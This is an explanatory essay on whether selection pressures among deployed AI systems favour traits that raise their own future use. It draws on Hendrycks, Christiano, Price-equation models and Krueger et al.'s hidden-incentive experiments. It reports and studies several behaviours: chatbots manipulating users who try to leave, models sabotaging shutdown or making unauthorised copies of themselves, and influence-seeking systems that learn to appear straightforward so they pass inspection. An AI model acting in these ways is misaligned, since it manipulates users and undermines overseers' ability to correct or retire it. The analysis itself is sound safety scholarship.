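# Whether selection among deployed AI systems favours those that increase their own future use

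## The question and the terms it needs

Selection among deployed AI systems is the process by which some stay in use and become the starting point for later systems, while others disappear. Companies test new versions against old ones, retrain systems on user behaviour, and retire those that few people choose. The question is whether this process favours systems that make their own continued use more likely, even where nobody gave them a goal of surviving.

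In an invented example, a company has two versions of a chatbot that an expert who read every conversation would rate as equally good. One version stops once it has answered. The other often ends by hinting at a further tip or an odd fact that it will explain if the user asks. The company runs an A/B test, giving each version to a random half of its users for a month. At the end of the month, 40 per cent of the people with the plain version are still coming back, compared with 43 per cent of those with the hinting version. The company reasonably takes returning users as a sign of satisfied users, so it keeps the version with the hints and builds next year's model on it. It has selected a chatbot with a habit that increases the chatbot's own future use, although the engineers never asked for one and nothing in the chatbot represents a future.

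At least one deployed model has produced replies of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not say in the entry where the phrasing came from or whether it affected how much people used the model.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, supply cruder examples. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT wrote the user's half, and the researchers said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which included telling the user it was too early to leave, implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and carrying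 on as if the user had not said goodbye. Counting replies cannot show whether designers wrote these tactics in or whether the tactics survived because they worked.

### Where systems stay or go

The life of a deployed system has seven steps, and a different party does the choosing at different steps.

| Step | What stays or goes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Patterns of behaviour within one model | The training algorithm, by a score that developers chose |
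| Testing | Whole candidate models | Developers |
| Release | A place in the product: default, menu option or none | The company |
| Use | Shares of conversations and tasks | Users, and firms that build on the system |
| Feedback | Records of what users liked or came back for | Users supply them; developers choose which to collect |
| Retraining | Features of the old version that the new one takes over | Developers, through the model and data they start from |
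| Replacement | The old system itself | The company, often with an eye on how many people still use it |

Selection within training works on parts of a single network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, the circuit that made it reach for nearby trash gains influence over its behaviour. Developers then judge the trained model by other signals, such as test results or their impression of working with it, and decide whether to release it or train again. From there on, selection is between whole systems, and a system's success depends on what the people choosing notice.

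OpenAI's notes record several such choices. In May 2025 the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT "by popular demand". In June it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. In January 2026 it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster responses. In May 2026 it announced that o3 and GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT, saying that it retires older models with "limited usage".

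OpenAI considers use when it decides which models to keep, though the o4-mini case shows that other factors can override it. The retirements also show that use can be a poor measure of quality. By the time OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5, only paying customers could reach them, and only through a settings page, so this placement must explain some of their low usage.

### Use beyond merit

On one reading, the answer is obviously yes, because people use systems that are useful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) bases an optimistic case on this reading. It argues that natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful, and that neither this pressure nor the learning algorithms would produce a wish to dominate.

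Companies can rarely select directly for usefulness. They select on signs of it, such as ratings, renewals and returning users, and a system's behaviour can improve those signs without making the system more useful. This makes the substantive reading possible, in which systems gain more use than their quality justifies by affecting the process that chooses them.

*Deployment* is the use of an AI system on real tasks or with real users, including work inside the company that built it. It is measured by how much and for how long people use the system.

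*Merit* is how well a system does the job its users and developers want done, judged with full information. Speed is part of good service, so the shorter thinking time in GPT-5.2 adds to its merit if users would still choose it after seeing any mistakes it caused. If they wouldn't, their preference for the faster version overstated its merit. Nobody has full information in practice, so companies can't measure merit directly, but the concept is useful for reasoning and for experiments that can hold quality fixed.

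A *self-promoting trait* is a feature that increases a system's later deployment for reasons other than merit. The same feature may also increase deployment on merit. For example, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations gives better answers, but it also gives its user a reason not to switch to a rival that would have to start from nothing. The memory is self-promoting only because of this second effect.

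An *explicit survival objective* is a goal of staying in operation that either the designers wrote into the system or the system itself represents and pursues. The chatbot with the hints has a self-promoting trait but no explicit survival objective.

Three questions then decide whether a given case belongs to the substantive reading:

1. At equal merit, does the trait raise later deployment?
2. Do later systems inherit it?
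3. Did it arise without anyone intending it?

Holding merit equal rules out the trivial reading that better systems get used more, since any remaining advantage must come from something other than merit. This condition is also the hardest to meet with real products, because versions differ in dozens of ways at once and a better model may well also have a catchier style.

Inheritance matters because a trait can build up over time only if later versions inherit it. In the chatbot case, the company builds the next model on the winner, and it might also train on the winner's conversations, which contain the hints. If the company instead trained each model from scratch on data that earlier versions hadn't influenced, it could run the same A/B test for years without the habit building up.

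The question about intention separates selection from ordinary product design. If a team adds the teasers to increase use, the team's plan explains them and selection adds little. The question also helps with an awkward case in the definition of merit. A company that depends on advertising may want returning users as an end in itself, in which case the teaser does part of what the developer wants. It would be odd to call that merit without qualification, but it is at least a human choice for which people can be held responsible.

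But intention comes in degrees. Engineers have adopted the teasers, whatever their origin, if they saw the numbers rise, read the transcripts and kept them, but not if they never looked. Many real cases probably lie in between, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests), which led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

### Selection and instrumental convergence

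Instrumental convergence is another, better-known argument for expecting AI systems to keep themselves running. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich treat this argument as separate from the one about selection and discuss only selection.

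The argument for instrumental convergence assumes that a system has a goal, represents shutdown as an obstacle to it, and can act on that knowledge. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Selection requires none of them. For example, a closing line can make readers more likely to return even if the model has no representation of the future.

According to *The behavioral selection model*, in both kinds of system, a pattern inside an AI gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The pattern may be as simple as a tendency to close every open bracket, or as elaborate as a long-term plan.

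The two arguments overlap in the most elaborate cases. The post describes "schemers", systems that seek deployment because it would help them reach some further goal, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a "deployment influence seeker", which wants to be selected as an end in itself. Either kind of system, if it arose, would do well in a process that rewards getting deployed. Selection could therefore produce an explicit survival objective, though it doesn't require one.

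The arguments also lead to different expectations. An agent whose goal is to keep running should respond to a new threat in new ways, and more cleverly as it becomes more capable. A trait that merely happened to raise the return rate is suited only to the conditions under which it spread. The chatbot with the hints does nothing to stop an engineer from deleting it. If the company starts counting solved problems instead of returning users, the hints lose their advantage in the next comparison.

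In a shutdown test, researchers tell a model that they are about to switch it off and watch whether it interferes. If the model sabotages the shutdown, that is some evidence for instrumental convergence, although the model might also be imitating stories in its training text. The result alone is not evidence that selection favours such models, because the test observes one system and does not compare its later deployment with that of others.

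The effect on deployment could even be negative, since a developer who catches a model resisting shutdown has a strong reason to retrain it or hold it back. *The behavioral selection model* makes roughly this point about pre-release checks in general. Such checks work against many unwanted motivations, but not when a system aims to be deployed and is skilled enough to pass them.

Reports of AI systems copying themselves need the same care. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. Although the three are among the writers most worried about AI evolution, they add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They are concerned that the ability, wherever it came from, would let evolution begin outside human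 control.

### From Butler to evolvable AI

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever and suggested that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler expected harm even from selection in this seemingly trivial sense. Machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, and more people were devoting their working lives to this every day. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and argued that if this was already impossible, people's servitude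 had begun. He later developed these ideas in *Erewhon*, according to an article in the Papers Past newspaper archive.

Boudry and Friederich observe that many early predictions of this sort took evolution to be a march towards perfection, with machines as the obvious next stage. Recent work starts from explicit conditions for selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich replied that people breed AI for traits they like, much as they breed dogs. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that the paper overstated how close the dangerous kind was. Rana and Singh,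 in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), found the distinction useful but said that regulators could do little with it until someone turned it into measurable thresholds.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, revisit the consoling idea in Butler's letter that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depend on them. In their mathematical model, lineages of AI systems (chains in which each system derives from the one before) sometimes suffer failures that affect all their copies at once, and people help to restore them. Selection can then favour systems that use resources to help humans, even if this slows their own immediate spread, provided that people preferentially restore the systems that helped. The advantage disappears if people's accuracy in telling the helpful systems from the rest falls below a certain level,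 even for systems that cannot recover without human help.

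## When selection acts on AI systems, and how strong it must be

Natural selection requires neither genes nor living things. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for it, which many later writers have adopted in some form. Members of a population must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and fitness must be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Lewontin later broadened the third condition to require that offspring resemble their parents in their traits (heredity), and Hendrycks uses a similarly broad condition. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and included cultural as well as genetic inheritance. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can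 use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

For AI systems, *fitness* is the rate at which a system or its features pass into later deployment. The term does not imply quality or intent. *Heredity* is the resemblance between a later system and the earlier ones that developers built it from or trained it on. Fitness depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments on RNA molecules multiplying in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, a mutant form doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary form every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, the fitness of the chatbot's hints depends on what the company counts.

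### How AI development meets the conditions

Hendrycks argues that AI development will probably satisfy all three conditions. He expects variation among many systems, rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to suit themselves. He adds that a group of differing models is more accurate than one model, which gives developers another reason to keep several. Some variation plainly exists already, but selection can act on a trait only if systems differ in that trait. For example, no test could favour chatbots that end their answers with a hint if every chatbot on the market did so.

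Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and requires only that resemblance be above zero. Developers can modify an earlier model, train a new one on data that the old one produced, or have the new one imitate the old. Even when they start from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This is enough to meet the condition, but it doesn't follow that every trait passes on equally well. An architecture could last through ten rebuilds while a habit of speech disappears in the first. Researchers can measure how much related models resemble each other.

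In discussing differential fitness, Hendrycks lists traits that might spread among AI systems. A system that is useful, or only appears useful, will gain more users. Trainers reward answers they believe to be true, so where they are wrong, a model does better by repeating their mistake. A system can also last longer by avoiding deactivation. People are more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one embedded in daily operations. A system could make them more reluctant by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it unreliable, or by becoming something its operators depend on for their success or basic needs. Hendrycks also includes the pursuit of power and resources, which could help a system secure further adoption.

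Usefulness counts as merit, while the other traits are self-promoting to the extent that they bring a system more use than its usefulness would. Hendrycks presents them as possibilities and gives no figures for how much any of them raises deployment. One of his examples suggests that being embedded doesn't guarantee continued use. Microsoft once made Internet Explorer hard to avoid. Some websites required it, and users couldn't remove it. People still left as the browser fell behind and gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft released the final version in 2022.

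### From selection to selfish systems

The three conditions do not determine the direction of change. Hendrycks says that car designs, languages and musical genres also meet them, and that the cars that sell better are the reliable or economical ones. The claim that selection favours selfish systems is therefore a separate premise. Hendrycks argues separately that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

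He uses "selfish behaviour" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no selfish intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, reaches its next host without planning to, by making an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. An AI system could likewise make people dependent on it without intending to, so this part of the argument is sound.

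The same definition makes the conclusion that selection favours the selfish nearly circular, because anything that spreads has features that helped it spread, unless harming others is part of what helped. Hendrycks often counts an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless as selfish, but that system may have been adopted because it does the job better. The narrower claim worth testing is that, over many rounds of selection, traits that increase deployment by means other than merit do better than usefulness.

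Hendrycks's most concrete argument for something like this is that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told to avoid detection. Most of the time the two behave alike, but when breaking the law would help and nobody is watching, the second agent does better, and firms that use it gain on their rivals. The size of this advantage depends on how often people catch the agent breaking the law, since exposure can end a system's deployment. Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms by which evolution produced cooperation among animals would not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only as long as humans have something to offer in return, and kin selection favours helping those who share the helper's information, but humans mostly don't share an AI's information.

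In an appendix, he adds that selfishness in his sense does not imply self-preservation or the pursuit of power, because either can lower fitness. For example, an agent that hoards resources may spread less well than one that gives some of them to similar agents. So even if the premise about selfishness is correct, it doesn't follow that the systems that spread will resist shutdown. Boudry and Friederich reject the premise for AI as developers now build it, because people do the selecting.

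### Cowen's demand for a model

Hendrycks made his case without a formal model, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in April 2023 in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models and that Hendrycks had applied none of them. He put Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom at above 80 per cent, and asked how well tested a model should be before its author announces such a figure.

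He wanted any model to include two things. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He questioned whether this would favour ruthlessness, and said he doesn't look for ruthless employees or research assistants himself. The second is that people can set terms for an AI as they do for an employee, and may stop investing in it if it shirks its work altogether.

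The objection is fair, because without a model nobody can tell whether the pressure Hendrycks describes is strong enough to matter. But the point about pleasing people supports both sides. A chatbot can please its users by flattering them, and Hendrycks's own list includes "only appearing useful". The outcome depends on how closely pleasing people tracks merit and how reliably people notice when it doesn't. Models have appeared since, including Lo and Zhao's and Harris's model of AI systems that build other AI systems, but a much simpler model is enough to show which quantities determine the outcome.

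### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price published a general equation for evolutionary change in the early 1970s. It applies to anything that has a measurable trait and leaves successors, and *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions the selection of music loops among its uses. In one common form it reads:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

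Here *z* is the amount of the trait in each system and *w* is that system's fitness. A bar marks an average across the population, and Δ marks a change. The left side is the change in the average amount of the trait from one round to the next.

The first term on the right is selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*,*z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, negative if they tend to have lower fitness, and zero if the two are unrelated. We divide by average fitness because only relative success matters. If every system doubled its use, none would gain on the others.

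The second term is imperfect transmission. For each system, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between its successors and itself, and E is the average of these differences, with fitter systems counting for more because they leave more successors. The term is negative if developers remove the trait when they build the next version. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this term covers everything besides selection, so it includes deliberate correction, copying errors and accidental drift in training.

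The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is just what a child learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. It is also useful for checking arguments about AI, since claiming that selection will spread a trait requires an estimate of the first term, while expecting developers to remove the trait requires an estimate of the second.

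Lewontin's three conditions don't guarantee that a population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives an example with twelve individuals in which a trait raises fitness and offspring strongly resemble their parents, but with a slight tendency to have less of the trait. The two effects cancel, and the next generation is exactly like the last. Developers who keep correcting a habit in chatbots could cancel selection for it in the same way.

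### A six per cent advantage

Suppose two variants of a system have equal merit and each begins with half of all use. One has a self-promoting trait that gives it a fitness of 1.06, and the other has a fitness of 1.00. If *z* is 1 for a system with the trait and 0 for one without it, the average of *z* is the share of carriers. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes this application as common.

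After one cycle the carriers have 0.53 units of use out of a total of 1.03, or 51.5 per cent. Price's equation gives the same answer, since dividing the covariance of 0.015 by the average fitness of 1.03 gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. The gain compounds, and after twelve cycles the carriers have about 67 per cent of total use.

If developers remove the trait from a fraction *m* of its carriers in every cycle, the carriers multiply by 1.06(1−*m*) each time. When this number is below 1, their share falls even if the trait is rare and nearly all their competitors lack it, so the trait persists only if *m* is below about 5.7 per cent. If *m* is 2 per cent, the share of carriers settles near 65 per cent, where the gain from selection equals the loss from correction. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls this kind of equilibrium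 a balance between "selective improvement" and "transmission decay".

| Carriers that developers correct each cycle | Share with the trait after 12 cycles | After 50 cycles | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 95% | 100% |
| 2% | 55% | 62% | 65% |
| 5% | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 6% | 35% | 18% | 0% |
| 10% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a fitness of 1.06 for any real chatbot habit. In general, a trait with an advantage *s* disappears if developers correct more than *s*/(1+*s*) of its carriers per cycle, which is roughly *s* when *s* is small. Modest but steady correction is therefore enough to eliminate a trait with a small advantage. If the advantage were 50 per cent, developers would have to correct more than a third of the carriers every cycle.

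Keeping the rate steady matters as much as its level. In the bottom row, 3 per cent of systems still have the trait after fifty cycles. If the developers then stopped looking because they thought the problem was solved, systems with the trait would again account for half of all use about sixty cycles later. A rate barely above the threshold works very slowly, as the row for 6 per cent shows.

The example assumes that use shifts gradually, as it might when thousands of customers each decide for themselves. But if a company runs one A/B test and keeps only the winner, a variant with the trait that wins by any margin the company trusts, even a small one, goes from half of use to all of it in a single cycle. Central control also makes correction easier, because the company can remove the trait from every copy with one decision. For systems inside one company, the size of the advantage may therefore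 matter less than whether anyone recognises the trait as a fault.

The least realistic assumption is probably that developers are equally likely to catch every system with the trait. Suppose the trait has two forms with the same advantage, and developers correct 6 per cent of systems with the obvious form each cycle but only 1 per cent of those with the subtle form. Relative to systems without the trait, the obvious form then shrinks slightly while the subtle form grows by almost 5 per cent a cycle, so correction selects for subtlety.

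### Christiano's influence-seeking patterns

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty four years before Hendrycks's paper, in the post *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote about patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns exist, they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. A commenter on the post restated this as selection, writing that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so, and that they spread if people produce them and don't weed them out.

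Christiano's explanation of how influence-seeking policies might arise starts with training. Machine learning tries out many policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. A sufficiently sophisticated policy that wanted influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. In Price's terms, the covariance between wanting influence and the training score could then be close to zero. Training would neither favour such a policy over one that simply does its job nor remove it, and any advantage would come in deployment.

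He said that he didn't know how often this would happen. He worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what developers intend. On the other hand, training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a model might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

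Christiano's argument about correction bears most directly on the worked example. If developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. He argues that suppression works only while those doing it understand more than the systems they are checking. If he is right, the fraction *m* falls as systems get better at passing inspection, so developers can't hold it constant, and it could drop below the threshold even if they keep up their efforts.

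Christiano's claim is stronger than Hendrycks's in one respect, because it needs systems that understand the world and adapt their behaviour to reach a goal. It therefore relies partly on instrumental convergence, whereas Hendrycks's argument also covers systems with no goals. Hendrycks treats competition as the main pressure towards selfishness, while Christiano lists it among the things that might restrain an influence-seeking pattern. Both could be right, since competition may limit the power of any one system and still push all of them towards selfish behaviour.

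### What counts as a generation

Twelve cycles could take three months or several decades, depending on what the population consists of. In biology the unit of selection is usually the organism. For AI it could be a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a network), a version, a product, a training recipe or a company. The paces in the table below are assumptions chosen to show how much the unit matters.

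| Unit | One cycle | Twelve cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone adapts a copy and passes it on | 3 months, at one a week |
| Version | A company replaces one release with the next | 1 year, at one a month |
| Training recipe | A company trains a new model from the start | 12 years, at one a year |
| Product | A company or a rival builds a successor to it | 24 years, at one every two years |
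| Company | Customers and investors abandon one firm for another | 60 years, at one every five years |

The difference is larger for a trait that starts out rare. A trait with a 1 per cent share of use and an advantage of 6 per cent takes 79 cycles to reach half of all use. That is a year and a half at one cycle a week, but 79 years at one cycle a year, and the market would almost certainly change in that time.

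Hendrycks expects the fast end of this range. He argues that the number of generations is what counts, and that several AI generations could pass in minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. But copying a file a million times produces no selection unless the copies differ and something favours some of them over others. If systems are selected by whether users come back within a month, each cycle takes at least a month, however fast the computers are. His estimate is more plausible where software evaluates the systems in seconds.

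A shorter generation time can also be an advantage in itself. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each leave two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The faster type doubles every day, while the slower type grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day, so the faster type takes over. By the same reasoning, the behaviour of a line of models that a company can update quickly might spread faster than that of a line that takes a year to rebuild, even if users respond no differently to any single version.

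David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors helps to sort out the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that a replicator produces copies of itself, while an interactor interacts as a whole with its environment and so determines which copies increase. Users interact with a product, including its interface, price and default settings, but the next product inherits mostly weights, data and training methods. A default setting can therefore make a product popular and get its weights passed on, even though the weights did not contribute to that popularity.

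Godfrey-Smith's solution to this kind of problem is to say that selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait help to cause the differences in reproduction. A trait that becomes more common through luck, or because it happened to accompany something useful, has not itself been selected. Luck matters more when the population is small. A 6 per cent advantage should show despite chance among thousands of adapted models, but among a handful of leading companies, one lawsuit or one good hire could easily outweigh it.

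Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell. The mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a mould that contains only mutants dies. Similarly, the chatbot version with the hints could win the test inside the company but put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Users who tire of the hints may move to a rival, and the company would then lose more than it gained. The outcome depends on how strong each effect is and how soon it occurs, and the monthly test happens before users leave.

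Whether a trait counts as selfish depends on the unit of selection. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but Hendrycks points out that her death protects relatives that carry much of the same information. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary from a later textbook, treats information as the relevant level for AI and concludes that selection at that level will tend to produce selfishness. For example, a chatbot might advise its users to switch to the company's next model, which the company trained on the chatbot's conversations. The old version would lose all its users, but the habits the new model learned from those conversations would reach more people.

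## How an outer selection loop finds behaviour that training alone does not

The worked example started with some systems that already had the self-promoting trait, but training might have removed it first. Training adjusts a system towards whatever scores well at the moment, so it should remove a habit that lowers the score now but raises it later. However, most companies also run an *outer loop*, a process that compares whole trained systems and keeps some of them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated early on that an outer loop can bring such habits back, even if it uses the same score as the training inside it.

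Their main example is a news recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning its users' tastes or by changing the users, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that a system's outputs cause in the data or users it later encounters. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so encounters fewer collisions. But the recommender's developers wanted accuracy to come from better prediction, and the score is the same either way.

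### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe these situations with four terms. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. These terms describe only what a learning procedure tends to produce, not the learner's psychology.

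The recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. This incentive stays hidden if the algorithm learns from one click at a time and does not track who comes back. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many clicks may reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not act on the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard.

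A system may therefore behave well only because an incentive is hidden from it, without its developers knowing that they depend on this. A harmless-looking change to the training procedure could then alter its behaviour. Researchers can't easily check for this in a realistic system, because a learner that doesn't pursue an incentive may lack the capacity or data to do so. To avoid this problem, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

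### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way to tune settings such as the learning rate while networks train. Many learners train side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the algorithm ranks them, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Jaderberg and colleagues applied the method to machine translation, and Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* to train a model that generates speech.

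The copies include the weights as well as the settings, so they keep everything a successful learner has learned. This is selection with almost perfect heredity, in the sense used in the last section.

The outer loop can pick up delayed benefits because its ranking reflects everything that affected a learner's score, including how easy the learner's examples had become. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, so one that has made its environment easier still has that advantage when the algorithm ranks it. A step of ordinary training, by contrast, treats the current example as fixed and computes only which change in the output would have reduced the error on it.

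### A prediction that makes the next round easier

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and receives no input. Both numbers average zero, and *y*₂ always has a variance of 1. *y*₁ has a variance of σ² when a switch that the learner cannot see is on, and is exactly zero when the switch is off. The score is the squared error, so the best prediction in any single round is zero for both numbers. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for *y*₂, the switch will be off in the next round; otherwise it will be on.

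Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts zero for *y*₁ and just over 0.5 for *y*₂ has an error of about 1.25 on *y*₂ but, from the second round on, none on *y*₁, so its total falls to about 1.25. Krueger and colleagues count this as failing the test because they wanted the learner to predict well, not to change what it has to predict.

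Ordinary training doesn't find the trick, because after each round it moves the prediction for *y*₂ a little towards the value *y*₂ took, and these values average zero whatever the switch does. The reduction in error on *y*₁ comes a round later and has no effect on the prediction that caused it.

Population-based training can find this behaviour because the random values keep pushing each learner's predictions up and down. In a large population, a few learners will by chance have predicted more than 0.5 just before the ranking. They face an easier *y*₁, so they tend to rank well, and the algorithm copies them.

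The learner in this test consists of only two adjustable numbers, which are too few to represent the future or a plan, so it can't have an explicit survival objective. It still comes to act in a way that improves its own later circumstances.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner's own previous move takes the place of the other player's move.

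| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Training counts only the present reward, so a learner that works as designed should defect. Cooperation is therefore a failure in this test, because the learner gives up present reward to improve its own future.

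Learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training and a large population. The second test used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and learners failed it only when the population was large enough and the interval between rankings was short. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and frequent rankings give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

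Learners cooperated even when the algorithm ranked them after every round, on that round's reward alone. This is puzzling, because the benefit of cooperating arrives later. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we apply the same rules for a few more rounds, both defectors soon earn −1/2, the cooperators rank above them, and by the sixth round all five are cooperating again.

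A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 in its first round and is replaced before the benefit arrives. If learners were ranked every two rounds by their second-round reward, the cooperator would earn 0 against the defectors' −1/2 and would spread. So in this simplified version, which leaves out the training inside each learner, very frequent ranking can preserve cooperation that is already common but can't establish it from a single cooperator. In the experiments, the learners started with widely differing chances of cooperating, so cooperation was not rare to begin with.

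To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, which suggests that optimising over a longer period is enough on its own to produce it.

To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings, with no outer loop. If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But a Q-learner mostly repeats the action it currently favours, so its previous move is usually the same as its current one, and the two estimates can end up about equal. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, including three of the first five, where it cooperated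 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The Q-learner always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. But some learners went on cooperating when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. Q-learning can therefore reveal the incentive without an outer loop, though this route looks much more fragile.

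### Drift in a simulated news feed

The third environment was a simple model of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article that user will click and puts an article in the top position. The user's type then becomes more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much it likes the top article, and loyal types visit more often. The type also becomes more interested in that article's topic. This models the finding that people believe a claim more readily if they have seen it before.

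Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with an outer loop and 20 without, using matching random seeds and 20 recommenders in each. Every ten steps, the outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy and copied the better ones over the worse ones. It only copied recommenders and didn't tune any settings. The recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further than without the copying. The mix of users also changed faster, usually ending up as a single type within a few hundred steps.

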